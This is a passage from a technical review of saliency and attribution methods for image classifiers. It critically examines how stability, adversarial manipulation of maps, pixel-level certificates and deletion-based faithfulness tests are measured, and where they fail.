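Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable a map should be when the network itself is unstable depends on the map's purpose. Someone debugging a classifier may want to see every background pixel that affected the output, however erratic its influence. Someone trying to learn about the subject of the images would want only the evidence that the network uses consistently, and might reasonably ask for a map that is more stable than the network.

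### Similar according to the classifier

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, change the definition of a similar image. They object that a change that looks small to a person may be large for the classifier. In one of their examples, adding noise of up to 0.05 per value made a network misclassify about half of the altered copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. They count an altered image as similar only if it is close to the original and the logit for the predicted class has changed by at most δ:

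|S(x̃) − S(x)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

Their score is the average distance between the original map and the maps for such images. They produce the images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each original needs its own generator, trained on about 1,500 copies of that image. Training takes about three minutes at 224 by 224 pixels, so 1,000 ImageNet photographs would take about 50 hours. They tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (32-pixel images in ten classes) and chest X-rays, but not on ImageNet.

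Kiourti and colleagues used a well-trained and a badly trained network for each dataset, with accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5% on the X-rays. Their score ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both networks, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last on the good network and fourth on the bad one. They conclude that their score reflects the attribution method and not the quality of the network. The consistent ranking is weak evidence for this, because the score is a raw distance between maps. A method that always produces large values could come last on every network for that reason alone.

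The images may also be less similar than the definition requires. In the published formula, the logit term of the generator's training loss reaches zero only once the logit has fallen by at least δ, which is the opposite of the stated limit. Other terms keep the image recognisable and its class unchanged. But the examples use δ = 5, and a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148 if the other logits stay the same.

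A classifier can use different evidence to produce the same logit for two images. For example, the function f outputs 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a good map attributes the output to x1 in the first case and to x2 in the second. The distance limit ρ should exclude such pairs, but Kiourti and colleagues set no explicit limit when they train the generator.

### Four methods on 40,000 photographs

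Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar apply the simpler filter, an unchanged predicted class, on a much larger scale. They tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which resembles integrated gradients but takes gradients at randomly chosen points and adds noise to the image. The classifiers were three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and the transformer ViT-B/16. They altered 40,000 ImageNet photographs in five ways:

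- rotation by 15 degrees
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels
- a 1.5-fold increase in brightness
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1
- JPEG compression at quality 40

The published ImageNet averages are:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
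| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The methods ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10 and COCO. The COCO result adds little, because the networks used there had a new, untrained output layer, so their predictions were more or less arbitrary.

With the rescaling undone, the rank correlations are 0.93 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for integrated gradients, 0.16 for LIME and 0.14 for GradientSHAP. LIME's rankings were therefore mostly not preserved, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe them as comparatively well preserved. The composite of 0.457 for integrated gradients is barely above the 0.44 that unrelated speckle could score.

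The top-100 overlap doesn't suit LIME, because each of its superpixels here had about 500 pixels, all with the same weight. The top 100 pixels are therefore chosen arbitrarily from a much larger tie, so the overlap depends partly on how the program breaks ties.

LIME and GradientSHAP use random sampling, so they can also give different maps when run twice on the same image. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) treats this randomness as a separate problem and estimates how far down a map's ranking the order remains reliable. The suite's scores may combine this randomness with the effect of altering the image. Comparing two runs on the unaltered image would show how much of the instability comes from random sampling.

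### Tables that disagree

The published averages conflict with other figures in the same paper. The paper gives ImageNet's mean retention rate as 63.3%, but even the highest rates it lists for the five alterations average 41%. It also gives Grad-CAM's lowest ImageNet score on any architecture as 0.790, which is impossible if the mean over all four architectures is 0.722.

The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026), which lists every condition separately, explains most of this. The 63.3% is the average for rotation and noise only, and the average for all five alterations is about 25%. The 0.790 is ResNet-50's average in the supplement, where Grad-CAM's overall mean is 0.81. Giving more weight to conditions with more surviving pairs would raise that mean slightly, so it can't account for the published 0.722. Gajjar's web page for *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives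 averages over all three datasets that match the supplement, which suggests that the supplement is the better source. Averaging its ImageNet scores over the four networks gives:

| Method | All five alterations | Rotation only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

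The columns for rotation and noise are the most useful. About 55% of pairs kept their class after rotation and 71% after noise, but fewer than 0.1% did after a shift, brightening or compression. That is fewer than 40 of the 40,000 photographs, although the main paper states that no condition had fewer than 553 pairs. The low rates are also hard to believe because noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 is plainly visible and damages a photograph more than JPEG compression at quality 40 does. A processing error in those three conditions seems more likely than four standard networks changing their predictions for almost every compressed photograph.

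Grad-CAM ranks first for stability under both rotation and noise on every network, but its lead varies. Under noise, it scores 0.877 against 0.642 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50, but only 0.822 against 0.768 on ViT-B/16. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the method and much less on the network. That is true of their averages, but the ViT-B/16 scores are more useful to someone choosing a method for that network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* argues for reporting stability for each pair of model and method, after finding that the most stable of three chest X-ray networks changed with the attribution method.

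### Rotated photographs

When a photograph rotates, a correct map should rotate with it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe no step that rotates or shifts the second map back before comparing it with the first. A 15-degree rotation moves a pixel 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. A method that highlighted the same small spot on the goldfish in both photographs could therefore have a top-100 overlap of zero. This affects Grad-CAM less, because its cells are 32 pixels wide on the convolutional networks and the spot often stays in the same cell or moves to the next.

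The missing step also affects the conclusion that geometric changes make maps less stable than changes in brightness or noise do. On ImageNet, every method in the table scores lower for rotation than for noise, but some of the difference must come from comparing maps that don't line up. This can be corrected by rotating the second map back by 15 degrees and leaving out the corners, where the rotated photograph is black.

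### Why coarse maps look stable

Grad-CAM's resolution might explain its lead under noise. Alignment doesn't explain it, because noise doesn't move objects. Averaging independent noise over n pixels divides its standard deviation by the square root of n. A cell of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, so averaging over it cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 32.

Averaging attributions over each cell can greatly raise the correlation between two maps without making the method any better at finding evidence. Suppose the true attribution varies from cell to cell with a standard deviation of 1, and every pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. Two maps with the same true values but different noise have a correlation of 1 / (1 + 16) = 0.06. Averaging over each cell reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.125, which raises the correlation to 1 / (1 + 0.016)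 = 0.98.

By the same calculation, averaging could raise integrated gradients from 0.21 to more than 0.99, above Grad-CAM's 0.93. The real gain would be smaller, because neighbouring pixels share some of their noise and rotation moves the evidence. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid filters out local changes. To check this, one could reduce the integrated gradients maps to 7 by 7, enlarge them again and repeat the comparison.

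Results on ViT-B/16 hint that a map's resolution affects its stability. Grad-CAM's grid on this network is usually 14 by 14, so each cell covers a quarter as many pixels as in a 7 by 7 grid. Under noise, Grad-CAM scored 0.82 on ViT-B/16 and between 0.88 and 0.92 on the other three networks, whereas integrated gradients was most stable on ViT-B/16. Because only one transformer was tested, these results can't rule out other causes.

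SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image instead of neighbouring pixels, with a similar result. Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients on ImageNet from 0.93 to 0.48 and that of guided backpropagation from 1.09 to 0.41. They also proved that a smoothed map's max-sensitivity can't exceed the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around it. This holds whether smoothing removes errors or real detail, so the improved stability doesn't show which it removed.

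### The map that never changes

Smoothing taken to its limit produces a constant map. Yeh and colleagues point out that a "vacuous constant explanation" has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible. A fixed blob in the centre of the frame would also get a perfect composite of 1 in the suite, well above Grad-CAM. It would keep that score if the photograph were rotated, while a map that correctly followed the goldfish would lose points.

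ERIG can move towards this limit, depending on a setting called the temperature, which controls how evenly it spreads attribution. Myana and colleagues report that high temperatures give stable maps that no longer distinguish informative pixels from uninformative ones. They chose a temperature of 3, near which localisation was best, and on ResNet101 ERIG's maps overlapped the object masks about twice as well as those of integrated gradients. ERIG therefore does more than produce a constant map at this setting, but spreading attribution thinly may still explain much of its 8,000-fold advantage. If an output rises by 10 and all 150,528 values get an equal share, the map has a length of only 0.026. Even setting every value to zero would then count as a far smaller change than the 0.687 that integrated gradients scored.

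Computing the same similarity score between maps of unrelated photographs can reveal a constant map, because the fixed blob would score 1 there too. Grad-CAM would probably also score well above zero, since most ImageNet objects are near the middle of the frame. Only the amount by which its original score of 0.81 exceeds its score on unrelated photographs would be evidence that its maps are both stable and specific to the image.

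## What do worst-case attacks and certificates add?

Fifty random noisy copies of a photograph show how much a map usually changes, but someone trying to mislead the map's reader wouldn't choose the noise at random. Worst-case tests therefore search for the small change to the image that alters the map most without changing the prediction. Certificates are meant to prove that no change below a certain size can alter a given part of the map.

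### Small changes that redraw the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) ran such a search on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. The search could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It had one of three goals: to lower the attribution of the pixels that had ranked highest, to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or to concentrate attribution in a region chosen beforehand. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attribution moved to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

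As a control, they also changed every pixel value by 8, up or down at random. For the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the maps before and after had less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels in common, although their overall shape hardly changed. The changes found by search did far more damage, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They searched for a barely visible change to one photograph, say of a dog, that would give it the map of another, say of a cat. On VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet images per method, this worked for all six methods they tried, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP with the z-plus rule. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs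 typically moved by about 0.001. They got comparable results on three other networks. Avoiding plain derivatives therefore does not by itself protect propagation-based methods.

### Why a gradient map can turn so quickly

A function that returns the larger of two inputs is enough to produce the effect:

g(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the plain gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The points are only 0.014 apart, yet all the attribution has moved from the first coordinate to the second.

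Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the images that give a class the same score form a surface, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. For g, the points with output 1 form a line with a sharp corner at (1, 1), and going round that corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees. For networks with smooth activation functions, they prove a limit on how far the gradient's direction can turn:

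change in direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface ≤ β × C × distance along the surface

C depends on the network's weights. β is the sharpness of softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU that approaches it as β grows. A ReLU network has corners, where the curvature is infinite and the upper limit is useless. The distance along a crumpled surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that look identical may be far apart along it.

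Ghorbani and colleagues give a similar explanation using second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes, and add that large images make the problem worse. In their simplest model, a single neuron with weights w, changing every value by ε in the worst direction changes the gradient in proportion to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is 388 for an ImageNet-sized input and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change per value would have seven times the effect on the larger input. They did find CIFAR-10 maps harder to disturb. But with one neuron, every entry of the gradient scales by the same factor, so the heatmap's pattern stays the same. Moving attribution from a truck to a cloud takes several neurons whose corners lie in different places.

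The curvature account suggests smoothing off the corners. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the map from a copy of the network that replaced ReLU with softplus, with β around 1. This largely recovered the original maps from the manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one. When g is smoothed with β = 1, its gradient is steady, at (0.502, 0.498) for the first point and (0.498, 0.502) for the second. However, the smoothed function returns 1.69 at (1, 0.99), where g returns 1, so the steady map explains a different function from g.

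### Fault of the method or of the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient is "doing what it is supposed to do". It correctly measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at each image. On this view, the network is fragile and the map shows this accurately. The function g supports this view, since at each point only the larger input affects the output.

This seems right for the plain gradient as defined, but it doesn't help the person reading the map. Someone who sees the cloud highlighted will conclude that the network recognised the truck by its cloud, which implies that removing the cloud would matter. If greying out the cloud barely changed the "trailer truck" logit, the reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion even though every derivative in the map was correct. The defence is weaker for LRP with the z-plus rule, because its map can depend on how the network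 is written as well as on the function it computes, so the map need not correctly reflect any property of that function.

A method with a bad worst-case score may therefore still be faithful, but one shouldn't rely on its map when somebody else controls the image, or read much into exactly which pixels rank highest.

### Training the network for steadier maps

If the maps are fragile because the network's function curves too sharply, one can train a different network. In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) rewarded a network during training for having a gradient that resembled the input image. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between the top pixels of integrated gradients maps before and after an attack rose from 40% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.8%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the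 overlap rose only from 60% to 61%. Because the reward itself makes the maps resemble the photograph, their tidy appearance is not evidence that the network now uses the object.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that a larger learning rate, which makes training take bigger steps at each update, can also make attributions more robust and needs much less computation. Training with large steps can't settle where the loss curves sharply in the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the late stage of training, that flatness with respect to the weights tends to bring flatness with respect to the image.

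They tested this on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. To compute their sensitivity score, they scale both maps to length 1 and search for the image change that moves the maps furthest apart. Apart from a small penalty for changes in the output, the score ranges from 0 for maps with the same pattern, through 1.41 for maps at right angles, to 2 for exact opposites.

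| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

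The larger learning rate matches the penalty on gradients, which took about four times as long to train. In the last row, smoothing a ResNet-50 after training gives the steadiest maps in the table, but the network's accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues use the original network for predictions but take their maps from the smoothed copy, so it would be worth checking how well that copy classifies before trusting the maps.

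The gains often don't carry over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. These weights add up to 1 for each token, and a larger learning rate concentrates them on fewer patches. If all the weight is on one patch, an attack can in principle move it to another, a Euclidean distance of 1.41, whereas it can't move any weight if the weights have to stay even. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the gains by removing the rule that the weights add up to 1, but this requires training a new transformer.

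*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training, which trains on images altered to cause mistakes, with a filter that blurs an early layer's feature maps. It measures stability under noise, not under attacks on the map. On Imagenette, both steps made gradient maps more similar before and after noise. Relative output stability, where lower is better, worsened from 2.74 to 2.88 for the plain gradient with adversarial training. Adding a Gaussian filter reduced it to 2.77, while mean and median filters reduced it to 2.52 and 2.55. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% with the Gaussian filter added.

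The ordinary network in that study had much higher accuracy than the 77% in the table above. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and stopped once the training loss reached a set value, so their gains may not be the same for a fully trained network. They leave full ImageNet to future work. None of these techniques helps someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, because the steadier maps explain the network that would replace it.

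### A certificate for each pixel

A search that fails to find a damaging change doesn't prove that none exists. Certificates aim to supply that proof. Earlier ones put a limit on how far a similarity score for the whole map could fall. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately:

1. Compute the map and mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
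2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the photograph, compute a new map and mark its pixels in the same way. Do this many times (100 in their experiments).
3. Keep a pixel's mark if it holds with a probability above a threshold τ. Leave the pixel undecided otherwise.
4. Calculate the radius within which the kept marks are safe:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a share τ of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(τ) standard deviations above the mean. For τ = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 1.28, so the radius R is 1.28σ, or 0.19 when σ = 0.15. Anani and colleagues mostly use τ = 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.67σ, or 0.10 for the same σ.

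The formula works because changing the photograph by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. As a result, the probability of a mark can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ‖δ‖/σ). If τ is 0.9, a shift of length σ can lower the probability to 0.61 at worst, and a shift of 1.28σ can lower it to 0.5. Beyond that, the opposite mark could be in the majority. This bound doesn't depend on the attribution method or the network, so it applies equally to Grad-CAM, LRP and RISE.

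A certified pixel can't switch from mostly important to mostly unimportant within the radius, but it can become undecided. If its probability is only just above τ, a tiny shift can make it drop below τ. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one Anani and colleagues state, which is that a certified pixel keeps its label everywhere within the radius.

Using 100 copies also limits how strict τ can be. A pixel whose true probability was exactly 0.95 would keep its mark in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, which exceeds the 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate that Anani and colleagues allow. Even a pixel that keeps its mark in every copy therefore can't be certified at τ = 0.95, and the share of certified pixels did fall to zero for every method at that setting.

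### Twelve methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues certified maps from 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-152, a wide ResNet-50, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16, but did not run LRP or CAM on the transformer. They applied each method at the input and at the last spatial layer, and used three scores. The first is the percentage of pixels certified as either important or unimportant. The second, Certified GridPG, uses the same kind of mosaic as plain GridPG, but counts pixels certified as important instead of adding up positive attribution. For the third, the deletion score, they removed the certified important pixels, starting with the smallest K, and recorded how fast the network's confidence dropped.

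| Methods and layer | Pixels certified | Certified GridPG |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, input | Most | Near perfect at K = 10% |
| LRP (mainly z-plus), input | Second most | Near perfect at K = 10% |
| Occlusion, input | Fewer than RISE | Near perfect at K = 10% |
| Plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, input | Almost none | High |
| Activation-based methods, input | Few | Below chance |
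| CAM and Grad-CAM, last layer | Many on convolutional networks, fewer on ViT-B/16 | Near perfect at K = 10% |
| Plain gradient and guided backpropagation, last layer | Most on convolutional networks | Chance |

In the deletion test at the input of ResNet-18, removing the first batch of pixels lowered confidence most for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM. Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE have the best trade-off across the three scores. RISE also performed well on ViT-B/16, where most other methods did badly.

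A method can do well on each score without explaining the classification well, and some methods in the table do. The two methods in the last row produce almost the same grid pattern for every photograph, so nearly every pixel is certified even though the maps contain no information about the class. A high percentage certified is also easy to reach when K is small. At K = 10%, a method that drew fresh random noise for every copy would put each pixel in the bottom 90% nine times out of ten. That rate is above τ = 0.75, so with enough copies every pixel would be certified as unimportant. At K = 50%, almost none of the same method's pixels would be certified, so this setting is more informative.

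Certified GridPG has the opposite weakness, because undecided pixels don't count against a method. A gradient map with only a dozen pixels certified as important scores 1 if all of them are in the right cell. This is probably why the plain gradient had the highest certified GridPG at the input with R = 0.10 on ResNet-18, though hardly any of its pixels were certified. The deletion test removes more pixels for methods that certify more, which favours LRP and RISE regardless of whether they chose the right ones. A fairer version would remove the same number for every method.

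### Why RISE recovers

RISE does well here largely because Certified GridPG uses only pixel ranks. Its scores for irrelevant pixels are well above zero, which lowers its share on plain GridPG even when it ranks the cells correctly. If RISE ranked every pixel in the target cell above all the others, then with K = 25% every pixel marked important would be in that cell and the certified score would be 1. At the last layer, RISE was the only method whose certified score was higher than its plain one. The switch from shares to ranks is a simpler explanation for this than Anani and colleagues' interpretation that RISE's localisation improves under noise.

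The choice of K matters for the same reason. The target cell covers a quarter of the mosaic, so if all of a method's top 50% of pixels were certified, at least half of them would lie in other cells and the method could score at most 0.5. At K = 30%, which Anani and colleagues use to compare the trade-offs, this limit is 0.83. Part of the improvement they report at K = 10% comes from removing the limit.

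They credit RISE's high percentage of certified pixels to its random masks, in contrast to occlusion's fixed sliding square. RISE's coarseness probably helps too. Its masks start as a grid of 6 by 6 cells, and the map averages the responses to 6,000 of them, which would smooth out much of the effect of noise. RISE also takes a lot of computation, since one certificate at the input requires 100 maps, or 600,000 masked images for a single photograph.

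### What the guarantee covers

The certificate covers a majority vote over maps of noisy copies of the photograph, but not the map that RISE or LRP produces for the clean photograph, which an attacker may still be able to change. A user who wants the guarantee has to show the certified map, with its undecided pixels left grey.

That map partly describes how the classifier treats noisy images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.15 is the noise level that changed the predicted class of about 29% of ImageNet photographs in tests by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar. Some of the 100 maps may therefore come from noisy copies that the network assigns to a different class.

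The radius is also small. On the same scale, an attacker limited to R = 0.10 can change one colour value by about 25 of its 255 levels, or all 150,528 values by less than a tenth of a level each. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by 8 levels, which gives a total length of up to 12.2, or about 120 times the radius. A certificate of this size therefore doesn't rule out the attacks that prompted the research. Increasing σ extends the radius, but Anani and colleagues found that it left most methods with fewer certified pixels.

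Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that existing certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and often guarantee very little. They propose soft stability, a less strict guarantee that they can estimate from samples for any attribution method. They also find that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability.

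## Do well-localised and stable maps follow what the model computes?

A certificate guarantees at most that a map's marks won't flip, so even a certified map can leave out the evidence the classifier used. The two main tests of faithfulness are deletion and randomisation. Deletion tests alter parts of the photograph in the map's order of importance and measure how the classifier's output changes. Randomisation tests check how the map changes when the classifier itself is altered.

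### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores together with RISE. Deletion starts from the intact photograph and replaces its pixels with those of a reference input, highest attribution first. Insertion starts from the reference input and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order. With N pixels, the scores are:

deletion = (1/N) × Σ_k p(photograph with its top k pixels replaced)

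insertion = (1/N) × Σ_k p(reference input with the top k pixels restored)

Here p is the probability of the explained class. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose a photograph has four regions and the classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.95. If the map ranks the fish first, the probabilities after each deletion might be 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.1. If it ranks the gravel first, they might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.5. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so squaring every value in a positive map would change neither.

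Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, report both scores for ViT-B/16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They explain the predicted class and average over black, grey and blurred reference inputs:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| LeGrad | 0.17 | 0.57 |
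| MDA | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| TIS | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| AHA | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.12 | 0.65 |

TIS removes sets of tokens from the transformer and records its response, while MDA searches for the best order of patches for each image. Grad-CAM has the worst scores, although it was the most stable of four methods when tested on transformers under noise.

Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA, the new method in the comparison, directly on the deletion and insertion scores. AHA is a second neural network that takes the photograph as input and outputs a map. During training, they adjusted this network to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score, replacing pixel sorting with a smooth approximation because sorting has no useful derivative. The refinement steps repeat this adjustment on the image being tested.

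A good deletion score is weaker evidence for AHA than for a method that never used the score. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a method trained on single pixels could learn to confuse the classifier by replacing a few scattered pixels, without removing the object. They guard against this by ranking whole regions, varying the grid and penalising isolated peaks. They also report that AHA keeps its advantage on ROAD, a different deletion test, and when compared with ImageNet segmentation masks. Agreement with the masks doesn't show that AHA follows the classifier, because AHA builds on DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision network that may supply sharp object outlines whether or not the classifier uses them.

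### Blanked images are not photographs

When the probability falls after a deletion, the classifier may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to an image unlike any it was trained on. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth describe this ambiguity as a basic limitation of deletion curves in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They add that the curves also depend on how confident a network generally is, so scores are hard to compare between networks.

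*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) gives an example of a network reacting oddly to masking. The network gave an overhead image a score of 0.90 for "agricultural land", and the score rose to 0.99 when a black rectangle covered part of the farmland. Other fields were still visible, so a small drop or no change would have been reasonable, but hiding farmland can't have added evidence of farmland. A deletion test would have counted the rise against a map that correctly marked the covered farmland.

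The map also stops matching the image as pixels are deleted. The experimenter normally computes one map for the intact photograph, then uses it to delete pixels until almost nothing remains. Absolute values scored better than signed ones with this fixed map, but when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every step, the signed versions of input times gradient and integrated gradients did best. They suggest that the sign matters more when the altered image is still close to the one the map explains.

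### Three repairs and their costs

ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new classifier on blanked images so that they are normal input for it. The experimenter computes maps for the training images, blanks the top t% of pixels in each, trains the classifier on the result and measures its accuracy on test images blanked in the same way. The experimenter repeats this for several values of t, and a steep fall in accuracy counts as evidence for the map. Comparing ten methods at five values of t takes 50 training runs, even without repeats.

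The larger problem is that ROAR no longer tests the classifier that the maps explain. Suppose the original network recognises goldfish only by their tails, and a faithful map marks the tail. Once the tails are removed, a new network can learn to use the heads, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then give the faithful map a bad score. The new network can also learn to recognise the class from the shape of the blanked area, such as a fish-shaped hole. Hesse and colleagues call this class information leakage.

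*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random baseline in the original ROAR experiments. By contrast, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps from networks trained to mask out the important parts of an image pass ROAR.

ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original classifier and fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings. It deletes pixels in two orders and compares the results:

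ROAD = average over k of [p(least important share k removed) − p(most important share k removed)]

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 when the least important pixels are removed first, and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 in the opposite order, the score is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.575. ROAD avoids retraining, but filling in the removed pixels makes the images less strange without making them normal. A photograph with 80% of its pixels interpolated is a blur of colours, and the classifier was probably never trained on images like that.

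The in-domain single-deletion score, by Hesse and colleagues, limits deletions to a kind that the network can be trained to handle. They divide each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and blank only one patch at a time. Before testing, they fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one random patch missing, so that intact and damaged images appear in the same proportions in training and testing. They use the same fine-tuned network to test every attribution method. Because the missing patch is chosen at random, its position gives no information about the class.

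Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours. It barely changed accuracy on intact photographs, from 76.1% to 76.9%, but raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% when the most damaging patch was missing. The maps explain the fine-tuned network, which could use different evidence from the original. Hesse and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the two networks gave the labelled class. These differed by 0.049 on average, against 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Similar probabilities don't prove that the evidence is the same, but the last-layer channels of the original and fine-tuned networks also responded to much the same images.

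### What the in-domain score found

For each photograph, the score compares two lists of 16 numbers:

score = average over images of r(attribution sum in each patch, drop in the logit when that patch is missing)

Here r is Spearman's rank correlation. With four patches, suppose the logit drops by 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the attribution sums are 5, 1, 2 and 0. The drops rank the patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and the map ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The two middle patches are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2, and

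r = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

The table gives results for a standard ResNet-50. The last column shows the same test on the original network, without fine-tuning:

| Method | In-domain score | Without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random reference input | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference input | 0.196 | 0.208 |
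| LayerCAM | 0.192 | 0.302 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Input times gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Input times gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 |

After fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored about a third lower and no longer ranked first. Some of its advantage apparently came from how a network that hasn't been fine-tuned reacts to blank squares. The ranking otherwise barely changed with the training seed or when Hesse and colleagues filled the patches with noise or blur. The rankings for 4 and 64 patches correlated at 0.93 and 0.90 with the ranking for 16.

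Random maps would score an average of 0 over 50,000 photographs, to within about 0.001. The best methods are therefore far better than chance, but they still order the patches poorly. The scores also vary with the network's depth and normalisation, and with whether the map explains the logit or the probability. The table omits LRP because Hesse and colleagues tested it only on ViT-B/16, where a version made for transformers tied with integrated gradients for the top score.

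The target list is an attribution map produced by occlusion with a patch of 56 by 56 pixels, so occlusion with these settings would score 1 on any network. A low score therefore shows disagreement with occlusion at that scale, which isn't always a fault. If a patch of gravel is added to the earlier example, where either of two goldfish patches is enough, occluding any one of the three patches alone causes a drop of 0. A map that correctly ranks the fish above the gravel then gets no credit. A deletion curve does give it credit, because the outputs are 1, 0 and 0 if the two fish patches are deleted first, but 1, 1 and 0 if the gravel is deleted first.

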